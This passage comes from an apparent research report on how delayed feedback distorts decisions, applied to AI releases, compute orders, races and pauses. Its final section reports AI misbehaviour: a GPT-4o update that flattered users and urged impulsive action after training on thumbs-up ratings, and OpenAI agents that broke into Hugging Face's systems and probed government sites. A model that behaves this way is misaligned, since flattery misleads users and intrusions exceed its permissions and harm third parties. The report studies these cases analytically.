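| New product | Quarterly, with capacity after about a year | Five games | Loop strength changed between games | Scores rose, but the gap between easy and hard markets stayed |
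| Service firm | Short or long delay | Four rounds | Same throughout | Long delays drew people to the less profitable strategy |
| Software project | Hiring and defects had late effects | Years of real projects | Varied between real projects | Experienced managers finished late and over budget |

The experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests which conditions matter but doesn't prove it. The service-firm experiment is the most useful here because the researchers randomly assigned the length of the delay and kept everything else the same.

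An AI company learns within hours of releasing a model how many people are using it and whether its servers can handle the load, but some harms can take weeks or months to be discovered, as the Gemini models' intrusions did. If company leaders learn as participants in the service-firm experiments did, they will become good at judging the results they see quickly, which favour releasing early.

A company such as Anthropic often has another release within six months. But serious accidents are much rarer, so staff mostly see releases go well, whether or not the testing was adequate.

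The rules also change. Moving from a chatbot that answers questions to an agent that acts on other computer systems changes who can be harmed and who would notice. Staff who had learned from users' complaints about a chatbot would, in Paich and Sterman's terms, know only the surface facts about the previous model.

Executives get even less practice with capacity decisions. Computing arrives so long after the order that an executive would see the full result of only three to five successive orders in five years, and demand may have multiplied several times in that period. Pauses are rarer still, so almost nobody has decided on enough of them to learn from the results.

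Decisions within a staged release come closest to the conditions in which people learned. Each expansion involves the same model and similar users, and comes days or weeks after the last. A supervisor who expands a release five times sees five results from much the same system, provided that harms appear before the next expansion.

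## Do training and decision aids correct them?

Training and decision aids usually help people while they are using them, but researchers have rarely shown that the benefit lasts afterward or carries over to a different task. The best-supported remedy, and one of the simplest, is to estimate exponential growth one step at a time. Explaining how a system works makes people better at describing it, but does not reliably make them better at managing it. The experiments with people used simulated firms, an oil market and an epidemic, so they apply to AI decisions only by analogy. AI models given some of these tasks made several of the same mistakes.

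### Explaining causes

Most people in the experiments so far had little more than outcome feedback to learn from. Researchers have tried two alternatives. Cognitive feedback explains how a task works, for example by showing how its parts affect one another. Feedforward is help that people receive before they decide, such as a training session or a rule to follow.

*Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1993) compared three kinds of support on simulated software projects. According to Bois, in *Decision Support within Complex Systems*, one group saw numerical reports on the state of the project (outcome feedback), a second had graphs of the important quantities over time and a table summarising them, and a third had an hour of training beforehand. The group with the graphs and table did best, the trained group came second, and the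 group with outcome feedback did poorly. The graphs stayed on the screen throughout, while the training ended before the first decision, so the ranking may show that help at the moment of decision works better than help given earlier, whatever the help contains. According to *Exploration of Outcome Feedback*, this study was the only formal test of outcome feedback, whose value other researchers had taken for granted.

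Langley (1995), in *Building Cognitive Feedback into a Microworld Learning Environment*, tested whether such a benefit lasts. Over two weeks, 64 management students in London each played six games as a group of independent oil producers, deciding how much capacity to add in each of 25 simulated years. One group of students saw only their results. During the first three games, the others could also open help screens showing a diagram of the feedback loops, a suggested investment rule, or both. Nobody had help in the last three games.

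Students with help earned more than the others in the first three games, but the students without help kept improving, and by the sixth game the groups were about level. Among those who had seen only the loop diagram, the share who beat the benchmark fell from 56% in the third and fourth games to 35% in the sixth. The help seems to have brought students to the same level sooner without taking them any higher. They used it for an average of only seven minutes in the first game and just over one minute in the third. Each group had only about 16 students, and their marks depended on their written work instead of their profits, so the experiment could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

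*Testing the Effects of a System Dynamics Decision Aid*, by Gary and Wood, reports a similar result from a later experiment by Langley and Morecroft (2004). People who saw a map of causes did much better at first than those who didn't. They kept their gains when they no longer had the map, but by then the others had almost caught up.

An early advantage may matter more in AI decisions than in these games, even if others later catch up. A board deciding whether to release a new kind of model does not get six attempts, so help that improves only the first attempt would still be useful.

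### Showing people the loops

To study what people learn from a diagram of feedback loops, Gary and Wood gave 99 commerce students a version of Paich and Sterman's new-product game, in which sales boom and then collapse. Some ran a monopoly, while others faced a competitor and also had to set a marketing budget. Just over half practised using an interactive diagram before they began, then had access to it during their first three games. They could click on any arrow to read how one quantity affected another.

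After the third game, all the students took a test on which quantities affected which, and on how one quantity would change over time if another followed a given graph. They then played three more games without the diagram.

Students who had used the diagram did better on the test, and students who did better on the test later earned higher profits. But access to the diagram did not predict profits in the last three games. In every group, profits rose at first and then levelled off far below the benchmark.

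This result is weaker evidence against the diagram than it seems, because Gary and Wood tested its effect on profits while holding test scores constant, which would hide any benefit from better understanding. That benefit was probably small, since the diagram, the difficulty of the game, the students' confidence and the mental effort they reported together explained only about a quarter of the differences in test scores. Students also rated the diagram as moderately difficult, at 4.8 on a 9-point scale, so they had to work that out too.

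### Better instructions and a rule for ordering

Bois suspected that many people had never properly understood Sterman's investment game, in which participants ordered machinery that arrived late. He gave 150 students in Albany either the original instructions or a new on-screen tutorial, which explained how to keep supply and demand in balance and checked that students had followed. Half of each group also received a card with a rule that Richardson and Rohrbaugh had devised:

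order = 2 × depreciation + shortfall ÷ 2 − own orders not yet filled.

The card uses Sterman's ordering rule with a weight of 0.5 on the capacity gap and 1 on the supply line. When demand rises from 450 to 500, the shortfall is 50 and 50 units are already on order, so the rule gives an order of 100 + 25 − 50 = 75. The participant in Sterman's typical game ordered 150. Someone who followed the card throughout would score 67. The best possible score is 19, and Sterman's participants averaged 591.

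The tutorial and the card slightly improved scores averaged over two games. The results imply that the tutorial accounted for about 3% of the differences in scores left after allowing for the other factors, and the card for about 4%. The typical score across all the groups was still about 550, even after Bois removed 12 students with scores above 4,000. Some students threw the card away, and others tried the calculation but gave up. The card was also unclear about what to do when the shortfall was negative.

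The aids helped only the half of the students who strongly agreed that they had done their best. Bois concluded that poor motivation can hide the value of an aid. But students rated their effort after playing, when they knew how they had done, and those who had done well may have been more willing to say that they tried hard.

The students also took a test on the game after a practice round and averaged 55%. Sterman had argued that his participants had complete information about the system, but people can have information in the instructions without understanding it. Although his participants were probably better prepared than these students, some of what looked like a failure to use information may have been a failure to understand the game.

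Changing the display has had mixed results on the same task. Bois reports that when Richardson and Rohrbaugh (1990) showed the most useful quantities directly, half of the players did better and half did worse. Howie and colleagues (2000) improved scores by putting everything on one screen, but players' knowledge of the game remained poor.

### Graphs and tables

Atkins, Wood and Rutgers (2002), in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, gave people the same information about a simulated stock of goods as either graphs or tables. People given graphs made better decisions, but those given tables showed stronger signs of learning. Neither group took longer. A table may make people work out the pattern for themselves, which leads to worse decisions at first but helps them learn.

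If that is right, a graph would suit someone who has to make one important decision now, and a table would suit someone in training. A graph will not correct every mistake, as the department store problem showed.

### Knowing about a delay and handling it

Atkins and colleagues also recorded the reasons people gave for their decisions. Participants knew about the features that made the task difficult but could not deal with them, whichever format they had. Gary and Wood describe two failures that help explain this. People may not know how the parts of a system affect one another, or they may know this but be unable to predict what the system will do over time.

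A diagram helps with the first failure much more than the second. Someone could learn every link in a diagram of the word-of-mouth model and still not know that growth peaks when half of the market has joined. To find that out, they would need the formula or a month-by-month calculation. Similarly, a manager who knows that chips take 18 months to arrive still has to add up earlier orders and forecast demand for the month when the new chips will go into use to decide how many to order today.

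People do not seem to put in more effort as these calculations get harder. Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviews 33 experiments published between 1978 and 1997. In one of them, Diehl and Sterman found that people spent no more time on their decisions when the feedback loops were stronger.

Conversely, people can learn to control a system without being able to explain it. Hsiao and Richardson describe experiments by Broadbent and colleagues in which practice made people better at running a simple simulated system but no better, and sometimes worse, at answering questions about it. Sanderson (1989) suspected that participants had not practised for long enough. With up to two days of practice and a different measure of knowledge, skill and knowledge improved together.

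A written test is therefore weak evidence of how well someone will supervise an AI release. A safety manager may explain detection lag correctly in a training exercise and still read this week's low number of reports as good news.

### Courses

The evidence on short courses comes from one experiment. Maxwell (1995) gave students two days of training in simulation techniques and social welfare before they ran a simulated welfare system. According to Hsiao and Richardson, the trained students did no better than students without the training.

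Longer preparation looks more promising, but the evidence is less direct. Hsiao and Richardson report that business students did better in a property-market game than in one about oil tankers, perhaps because their studies had prepared them for it. In another experiment, economic aid workers with six to eight years of experience balanced conflicting goals better than postgraduates about to enter the profession. But people choose their own degrees and careers, so the groups may have differed from the start.

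Taking a course in system dynamics does not guarantee good decisions. Participants in Paich and Sterman's experiment were taking one, and they earned less than a quarter of the benchmark's profit. The experiment had no comparison group, so students without the course might have done even worse.

### Correcting estimates of growth

The coronavirus experiments had clearer results. Lammers and colleagues warned some Americans that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a constant pace, and told them that cases were doubling every three days. These participants judged recent growth more accurately and supported social distancing more than people who received no message, though they still underestimated the growth. Because the message contained both a warning and the doubling time, it is unclear which helped.

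Their experiment on estimating in steps avoids this problem because everyone in it knew the doubling time. The people who worked in steps gave estimates that were 173% higher, and they also supported restrictions more.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this with 124 German students in November 2020. The students learned that there had been 25,000 cases on one day and 50,000 three days later, and estimated the total 15 days after that. The correct answer is 1.6 million if the doubling continues. Students who worked in steps gave estimates 142% higher on average than the rest. Those students were also told to double the number every three days, so the effect of working in steps is harder to isolate than in the American study.

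Jäckle and Ettensperger also think that 10% to 15% of the American participants in the original data did not read the questions properly or clicked at random. Random answers tended to be too high, which made people look better at judging growth than they were. The main result held in the German sample, though the effect was slightly smaller.

Better estimates did not always change which measures people supported. The German students who worked in steps were more willing to accept limits on meeting other people, but their support for closing restaurants, wearing masks and moving part of school teaching online did not clearly rise. The sample was small, so the study could have missed moderate differences.

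Schonger and Sele tested question wording on 459 Swiss students and found that it matters a great deal. In their example, a country with 974 cases could slow growth from 26% to 9% a day, so that cases doubled every eight days instead of every three.

| How the question described growth | What it asked | Typical answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
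| Percentage a day | Cases avoided in 30 days | 8,600 | about 986,000 | 94% |
| Doubling time | Cases avoided in 30 days | 82,000 | about 984,000 | 87% |
| Percentage a day | Time gained before 1 million cases | 60 days | about 50 days | 44% |
| Doubling time | Time gained before 1 million cases | 50 days | about 50 days | 36% |

Even when growth was described in doubling times, the typical student who was asked for a number of cases gave only a twelfth of the correct figure. Asking about time instead of cases helped much more than using doubling times. Students who knew about the bias still showed it, so general awareness offers little protection. Schonger and Sele note that teaching people about exponential growth has worked in some studies and had almost no effect in others.

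By analogy, a supervisor could ask how many weeks remain before harm reports exceed what staff can handle, instead of how many reports there will be in two months. Staff could also write down the expected number of users for each week of those two months. Both methods take minutes. But all these researchers measured the effect in the same session as the help, so their results do not show whether anyone would use the method unprompted the next time.

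### AI models in the beer game

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-72B in the beer game, where the language models played the same four positions as people. All five showed the bullwhip effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the worst swings, although it had done best of the five on a simpler problem in which a seller chooses how much to order for a single period. In the beer game, deliveries arrive late and each order affects the next decision.

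In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran 20-week games with two older models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two that reason at greater length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. The models were given the probability of each level of customer demand. In every condition, they gave too little weight to the beer already on order, the same error Sterman found in people.

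The table shows how much orders varied when players saw only their own position and when they also saw the other players' stocks and unfilled orders. A lower number means steadier orders.

| Players | Median order variance, own position only | Median order variance, all positions visible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
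| People, University of Texas at Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 |

On average, the models were much less erratic than people, as Jiang and colleagues report, but a few people with extreme orders pushed the human averages into the thousands. The medians are closer, and the older models ordered about as unsteadily as the Texas group. The reasoning models did better, but only when they filled all four positions or took the retailer's. Replacing the wholesaler, distributor or factory with a stronger model raised the chain's total cost, because that model cut its own costs while reacting to the same distorted orders.

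In other experiments, some AI models had much lower costs than people. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) compared AI teams with more than 100 students who had played the game at Georgia Tech. Older models had about twice the students' costs. Costs were 33% lower than the students' with GPT-5 mini and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model.

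The results also varied widely between identical games. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 over 30 games, but its worst game cost 8,644, more than the average student team spent. Taking the most common answer from 10 or 100 attempts at each decision did not make the orders more stable. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a sound method for ordering, so repeated attempts mostly produced the same mistake.

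Several remedies lowered the models' costs. Limiting each agent's spending cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%, but Qwen-3 4B's by only 3%. Further training on the simulated game, with rewards based on the whole chain's costs, improved costs and reliability the most. In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning* (Boussioux, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people refined GPT-4o's instructions through a structured dialogue, which lowered its costs and made its orders steadier.

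The evidence on whether sharing information helps is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that it reduced the swings, although GPT-4o then tended to copy its partners. Jiang and colleagues also found that showing models one another's stocks helped. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, telling models the current customer demand lowered costs, but telling them about stocks or beer on order helped little and often made the swings worse.

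These experiments test AI systems directly, but on orders for beer, so they apply to orders for AI chips only by analogy. AI companies have also since replaced the models tested. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and current models may do much better still.

### Which remedies have held up

Among the remedies for people, only a few have support from more than one study.

| Remedy | Tested by | Effect | Did it last? |
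|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating growth in steps | Lammers and colleagues; Jäckle and Ettensperger | Estimates 173% and 142% higher | Not tested |
| Describing growth by doubling time | Schonger and Sele; *Intuition and exponential growth* | Smaller errors, but still large | Not tested |
| Asking how much time a measure gains | Schonger and Sele | Typical answer correct | Not tested |
| Explaining causes during the task | Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid; Langley; Langley and Morecroft | Better early decisions | Others caught up in the last two |
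| Interactive loop diagram | Gary and Wood | Better knowledge | No separate effect on later profits |
| New tutorial for the investment game | Bois | About 3% of differences in scores | Not tested |
| Ordering rule on a card | Bois | About 4% of differences in scores | Not tested |
| Graphs instead of tables | Atkins and colleagues | Better decisions | Weaker signs of learning |
| Two days of training | Maxwell | None found | No effect to test |

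The evidence for even the better-supported remedies has gaps. Langley took part in two of the three studies on explaining causes, so they are not fully independent. The later games in those studies were variations on the same task, and nobody tested whether the lessons helped in a different industry. Students in the loop-diagram experiment played their final games in the same three-hour session, and Langley's finished within two weeks. An AI company would need its directors to remember their training until the next difficult release, perhaps six months later, and apply it to a different kind of model.

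## What have experiments on AI races and AI advisers found?

In one experiment published in 2026, people racing a rival to develop a technology often chose the faster, riskier option, and they seemed to respond more to the rival's moves than to the size of the risk. In another, also published in 2026, people commanding a simulated naval battle with AI advisers changed their tactics after a loss, but often not the tactics that mattered most. Both main results are weaker than they first appear, and they apply to decisions about releasing AI only by analogy. The race resembles competition between AI companies, but the players' instructions never mentioned AI. People in the other experiment worked with AI systems directly, but their decisions were about naval tactics. Tabletop exercises do put people in charge of AI companies and governments, but their organisers have mostly published impressions,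 with few measurements.

### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps.

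Choosing Unsafe also paid more straight away. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 units of game money, compared with 1 for choosing Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2, compared with 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

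Choosing Unsafe carried a risk only at the end of the race, and only for a player who won or tied. That player might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of ten had a 36% chance of a setback. A player who lost the race kept the money from each round.

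Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, recording them publicly before collecting data. The first was that players would choose Unsafe less often under a 90% cap than under a 60% cap, but they chose it about 56% of the time under both.

The second prediction was that people's general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. To measure it, the researchers had each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The gamble a person picked did not predict how they played the race.

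The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing the first results. Players with this cap chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from the other two groups was barely statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the researchers recruited this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with the 60% cap. The difference was no longer significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and accounted for partners influencing each other.

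### What predicted Unsafe play

The other findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns after their predictions had failed. These findings need more caution because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some that arose by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players whose own last move was Safe were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high as when the rival had chosen Safe, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression gave a smaller ratio, about 1.3, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). That regression allowed some pairs to be riskier than others in general, which may have absorbed part of the effect.

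The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player one step ahead had about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe than one who was level. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another or in the preregistered regression. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, perhaps because people who often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so.

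Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect, because a rival's last move is partly a reply to what the player did earlier. A computer-controlled rival with a fixed sequence of moves would remove that problem and let researchers randomly assign players to be behind or ahead.

### Was choosing Unsafe a mistake?

Whether Unsafe was a bad choice depends on the cap and on what the rival does. The table shows how many units a player would earn on average by making the same choice throughout the race.

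| Player | Rival | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Under the 60% cap, two players who both stay Safe earn more than twice as much as two who both choose Unsafe. But if the rival chooses Unsafe, a player earns 27 by doing the same and only 5 by staying Safe. Trusting the rival is also dangerous, because a single Unsafe round can beat someone who always stays Safe. In a nine-round race under this cap, a player who chose Unsafe once against such a rival would win by half a step with a risk of less than 7%, and would earn about 103 on average.

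To find out what perfectly calculating players would do, Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies. A player could always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either one and then copy the rival's last move. They looked for Nash equilibria, combinations in which neither player can earn more by changing strategy alone. Under the 10% and 60% caps, players in equilibrium choose Unsafe in every round. Always choosing Safe is not part of an equilibrium under any of the three caps.

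Under the 90% cap, the only equilibrium is to start Safe and then copy the rival, because a player can earn more by losing than by winning. A player who does this against a rival who always chooses Unsafe finishes half a step behind but keeps the money from each round, earning about 17 units. A player who also always chooses Unsafe ties with that rival and earns only 7.

In equilibrium, players would therefore almost always choose Unsafe under the 60% cap and almost never under the 90% cap, but real players chose it 56% of the time under both. Rivalry could reasonably explain Unsafe play under the 60% cap, where players were more cautious than in equilibrium, but it doesn't explain why the higher cap had no effect. That lack of response is the experiment's closest parallel to Sterman's misperception of feedback.

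There are other explanations, though. Few people would work out on their own that deliberately losing is the better plan, and the prize was small. Many players may have chosen partly at random, since 56% is close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which people copy whatever earns more, and the simulation matched the data best when earnings had very little influence on who copied whom.

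The experiment is also weak evidence about the effects of late information. The setback came at the end, but players could see their current risk on the screen in every round, and an AI company has no such display. In the game, the setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so players may have had more reason to be careful than a company whose model harms other people.

Researchers have since given the same game to AI systems. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that people's choices varied more than those of frontier language models, which followed more extreme strategies. The study also extended the game to more than two companies.

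### Two AI advisers and one late score

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people adjust when they see the result only after a series of decisions. They analysed data from 26 people, who each played six games as the commander of an aircraft carrier and five aircraft against a computer-controlled enemy. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decided how many aircraft to send to defend the carrier and how many to attack the enemy's carrier. One AI adviser recommended a number for defence and another a number for attack. The battle continued while the player decided, with a limit of 30 seconds. At the end, the player saw a score based on the damage to each carrier, with negative scores shown as zero.

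The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft at once as soon as the enemy arrived. Players scored better when they sent defenders later and a few at a time. The timing of the attack made less difference, so players needed to overrule the defence adviser to improve.

Players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game, but were more likely to keep their timing after a good one. The difference was statistically significant among players who had kept the same defensive strategy (p = 0.002). Players' overall strategies also became more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins (p = 0.043), but Parakh and Feigh found no significant difference when they included smaller wins and losses (p = 0.135).

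### Credit assignment

Parakh and Feigh attribute these results to the difficulty of credit assignment, or tracing a late result to the action that caused it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A full naval game involves 14 choices, two in each of seven minutes, but produces one final score. After six games, a player has made up to 84 choices and seen six final scores, too few to show which choices mattered. The player has to work out both which minute went wrong and which adviser gave the bad advice.

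The AI advisers trained with a "critic", a second program that sees the whole game and estimates how good the current position is. This let them find out after each step whether their position had improved, without waiting for the end of the game.

Suppose an AI company shortens its tests, retrains a model and loosens a safety filter in the same month, and complaints rise three months later. The staff may tighten the filter because it is the easiest to change, and leave the shortened tests in place. If they had made one change at a time, or made each change for only some users, they could have compared the results and found the cause.

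### How strong the naval evidence is

The experiment doesn't show that delay caused the players' mistakes, because no one played a version that immediately explained what had gone wrong. No one played with a single adviser either. Players also saw a running score, so they had some feedback before the end.

The claim that players left their defence alone is also weaker than it seems. The main test of attack timing covered only cases where the defensive strategy stayed the same, so it could not show whether players preferred to change their attack timing or their defence. A second test, which let the defence vary within a limited range, gave a similar result for attack timing (p = 0.005). But a separate analysis found that players who had defended all at once, as the adviser recommended, were more likely to change strategy after a bad game than the most cautious players. Some players changed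 their defence after losing, although they often failed to find the approach that worked best.

Game difficulty is another possible explanation. Players faced easy, medium and hard games in a set order, and the game after a hard one was always easier. Someone who changed tactics after losing a hard game may have been responding to the weaker enemy in the next one. The tests Parakh and Feigh report do not control for this.

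The sample was small, with at most 130 changes from one game to the next, divided among several strategies and outcomes. Changes by the same person are not independent. All the participants played video games and were aged 18 to 39. Parakh and Feigh asked them about their reasoning but have not analysed the answers, so they have only inferred from players' moves that players blamed the wrong adviser.

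There was no human rival to explain the players' choices, but their response to losing may still have been reasonable. Holding back the attack keeps aircraft in reserve, which makes sense to someone who thinks the carrier lacked protection. The researchers identified the best defence by comparing strategies' scores across the games, which the players could not do. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, a poor score is therefore not proof of bias. The results fit the misperception hypothesis, but the players may also have been making sensible guesses from very little evidence.

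### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play the leaders of governments or companies in an imagined situation, and a facilitator guides the events. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 participants, divided into teams that represented the United States, China and large technology companies.

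In each turn, teams commit to their actions without knowing what the others will do, and the facilitator then decides the results. Companies develop increasingly capable AI until one or more can deploy a system that would transform society. A dice roll then partly determines whether that system is safe.

No team delayed deploying such a system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost all the games. Ignorance of the risks probably doesn't explain this, since many participants already knew about the dangers, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the system together, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader.

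These results come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also encouraged racing, since teams had victory conditions and the designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened. Teams often reached the most advanced system only in the final turn, when delaying its deployment would have meant never deploying it.

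The exercise therefore concerns AI decisions directly, but it is better evidence of how informed people behave under these incentives than of how they misjudge feedback. Rivalry and a fixed end to the game are enough to explain why nobody waited. Dice rolls also determined safety immediately, so players never had to act on early reports that understated the harm.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. One set concerned a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who worried most about safety were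 willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Both groups had the same information, so their disagreement came at least partly from their different fears.

A European exercise more closely resembled a decision about a model already in use. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

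Officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding to them. They also couldn't reliably assess FlowGPT themselves, so they had to depend on its developer's account of the risks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. Even someone who understood delays and feedback perfectly would have struggled without the necessary information.

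AI companies also run exercises of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson confirming that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios. The article gives no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exercises have changed any decision.

### The missing experiment

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which participants release an AI system, or pause its release, when the harms come late. The race game includes a human rival but displays the risk throughout. In the naval battle, the result comes late, but participants do not decide on a release.

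An experiment could study delayed feedback and competition together by asking participants to supervise a staged release, with a decision every week. Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups, varying whether reports of harm arrived immediately or three weeks late and whether the participant had a rival who was also expanding.

If people misjudge delay, participants who get late reports would expand too far even without a rival. If rivalry is the main cause, participants with a rival would expand too far even when reports arrive immediately. The group with both late reports and a rival would show whether each problem makes the other worse.

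Participants would need to know the length of the delay and the likely range of harm, so that the researchers could compare participants' decisions with a benchmark rule that used the same information. The researchers could also make the harm fall on someone else, for instance by deducting money from a charity donation. They could let some participants stop new sign-ups and others switch the system off for everyone, because the two kinds of pause prevent different harms.

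## How have AI companies and governments decided to hold back or withdraw models?

In five episodes in 2025 and 2026, companies and governments stopped the training, release or public use of AI models, mostly for a few days or weeks. Some of these decisions followed a visible failure, while others relied on tests, staff judgement or another company's mishap. The episodes are direct evidence about a kind of AI decision that researchers have yet to test. But there are only a few cases, most of the details come from the companies, and nobody can know what would have happened if the training, release or use had continued.

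### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, its staff had concluded that the model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. Late that night they changed the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

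Before OpenAI released the update, some of the staff who try out each new model by hand said that this one felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI measured their reactions. None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite its testers' concerns and later said this was the wrong decision.

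The users' approval was misleading because people often like a model that agrees with them. It had also influenced the training, in which a model learns to give more of the kinds of answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the score that had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the fault may have appeared only when engineers combined them. Testing one change at a time would miss such a nonlinear effect.

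In the service-firm experiments, long delays drew people towards options with quick returns, and something similar seems to have happened here. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds, while the results of bad advice may take months to appear. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

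OpenAI probably noticed the fault within days because flattery is visible in a single conversation. Two days of monitoring would not have caught a fault that appeared only in users' behavior weeks later. Restoring the old version also did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed its procedures so that problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality could block a release even when users liked the model. It also planned an extra test with volunteers before some releases. It set no condition for bringing the update back. The withdrawal was probably easy because an older version was ready to take over.

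OpenAI also decided to give testers' impressions more weight. That is sensible, but one case can't show how much weight they deserve. Outsiders learned about the testers' unease only because the release went wrong. If testers also have doubts about many updates that turn out well, acting on every doubt would hold back many harmless ones. To find out, OpenAI would have to count how many of the updates that testers doubted turned out well and how many turned out badly.

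### The US government takes two models off the market

In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to take two of its models off the market. They returned on 1 July. This was the only one of the five episodes in which the company did not make the decision.

The order also stopped more than most pauses do. In the earlier example of a release whose users doubled every week, stopping new sign-ups left all existing users exposed. Taking a model off the market ends that exposure at once, but users then have to move their work to another model or wait.

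Anthropic's sales do not show how much revenue the order cost the company. The models were withdrawn in the second quarter of 2026 and returned on the first day of the third, but revenue grew faster in the second quarter. It is more likely that fast-growing demand hid the loss than that the order helped sales.

The U.S. government did not then impose a general slowdown. In September, after OpenAI paused training for a second time, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

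### OpenAI pauses training twice

OpenAI first paused training in July 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped some training of its most advanced models, including an unreleased one called Astra. OpenAI said it used the time to better isolate its training systems, tighten network controls and expand monitoring. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also paused because it had judged that Astra, which played no part in the break-in, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own safety rules required a pause in development at that level.

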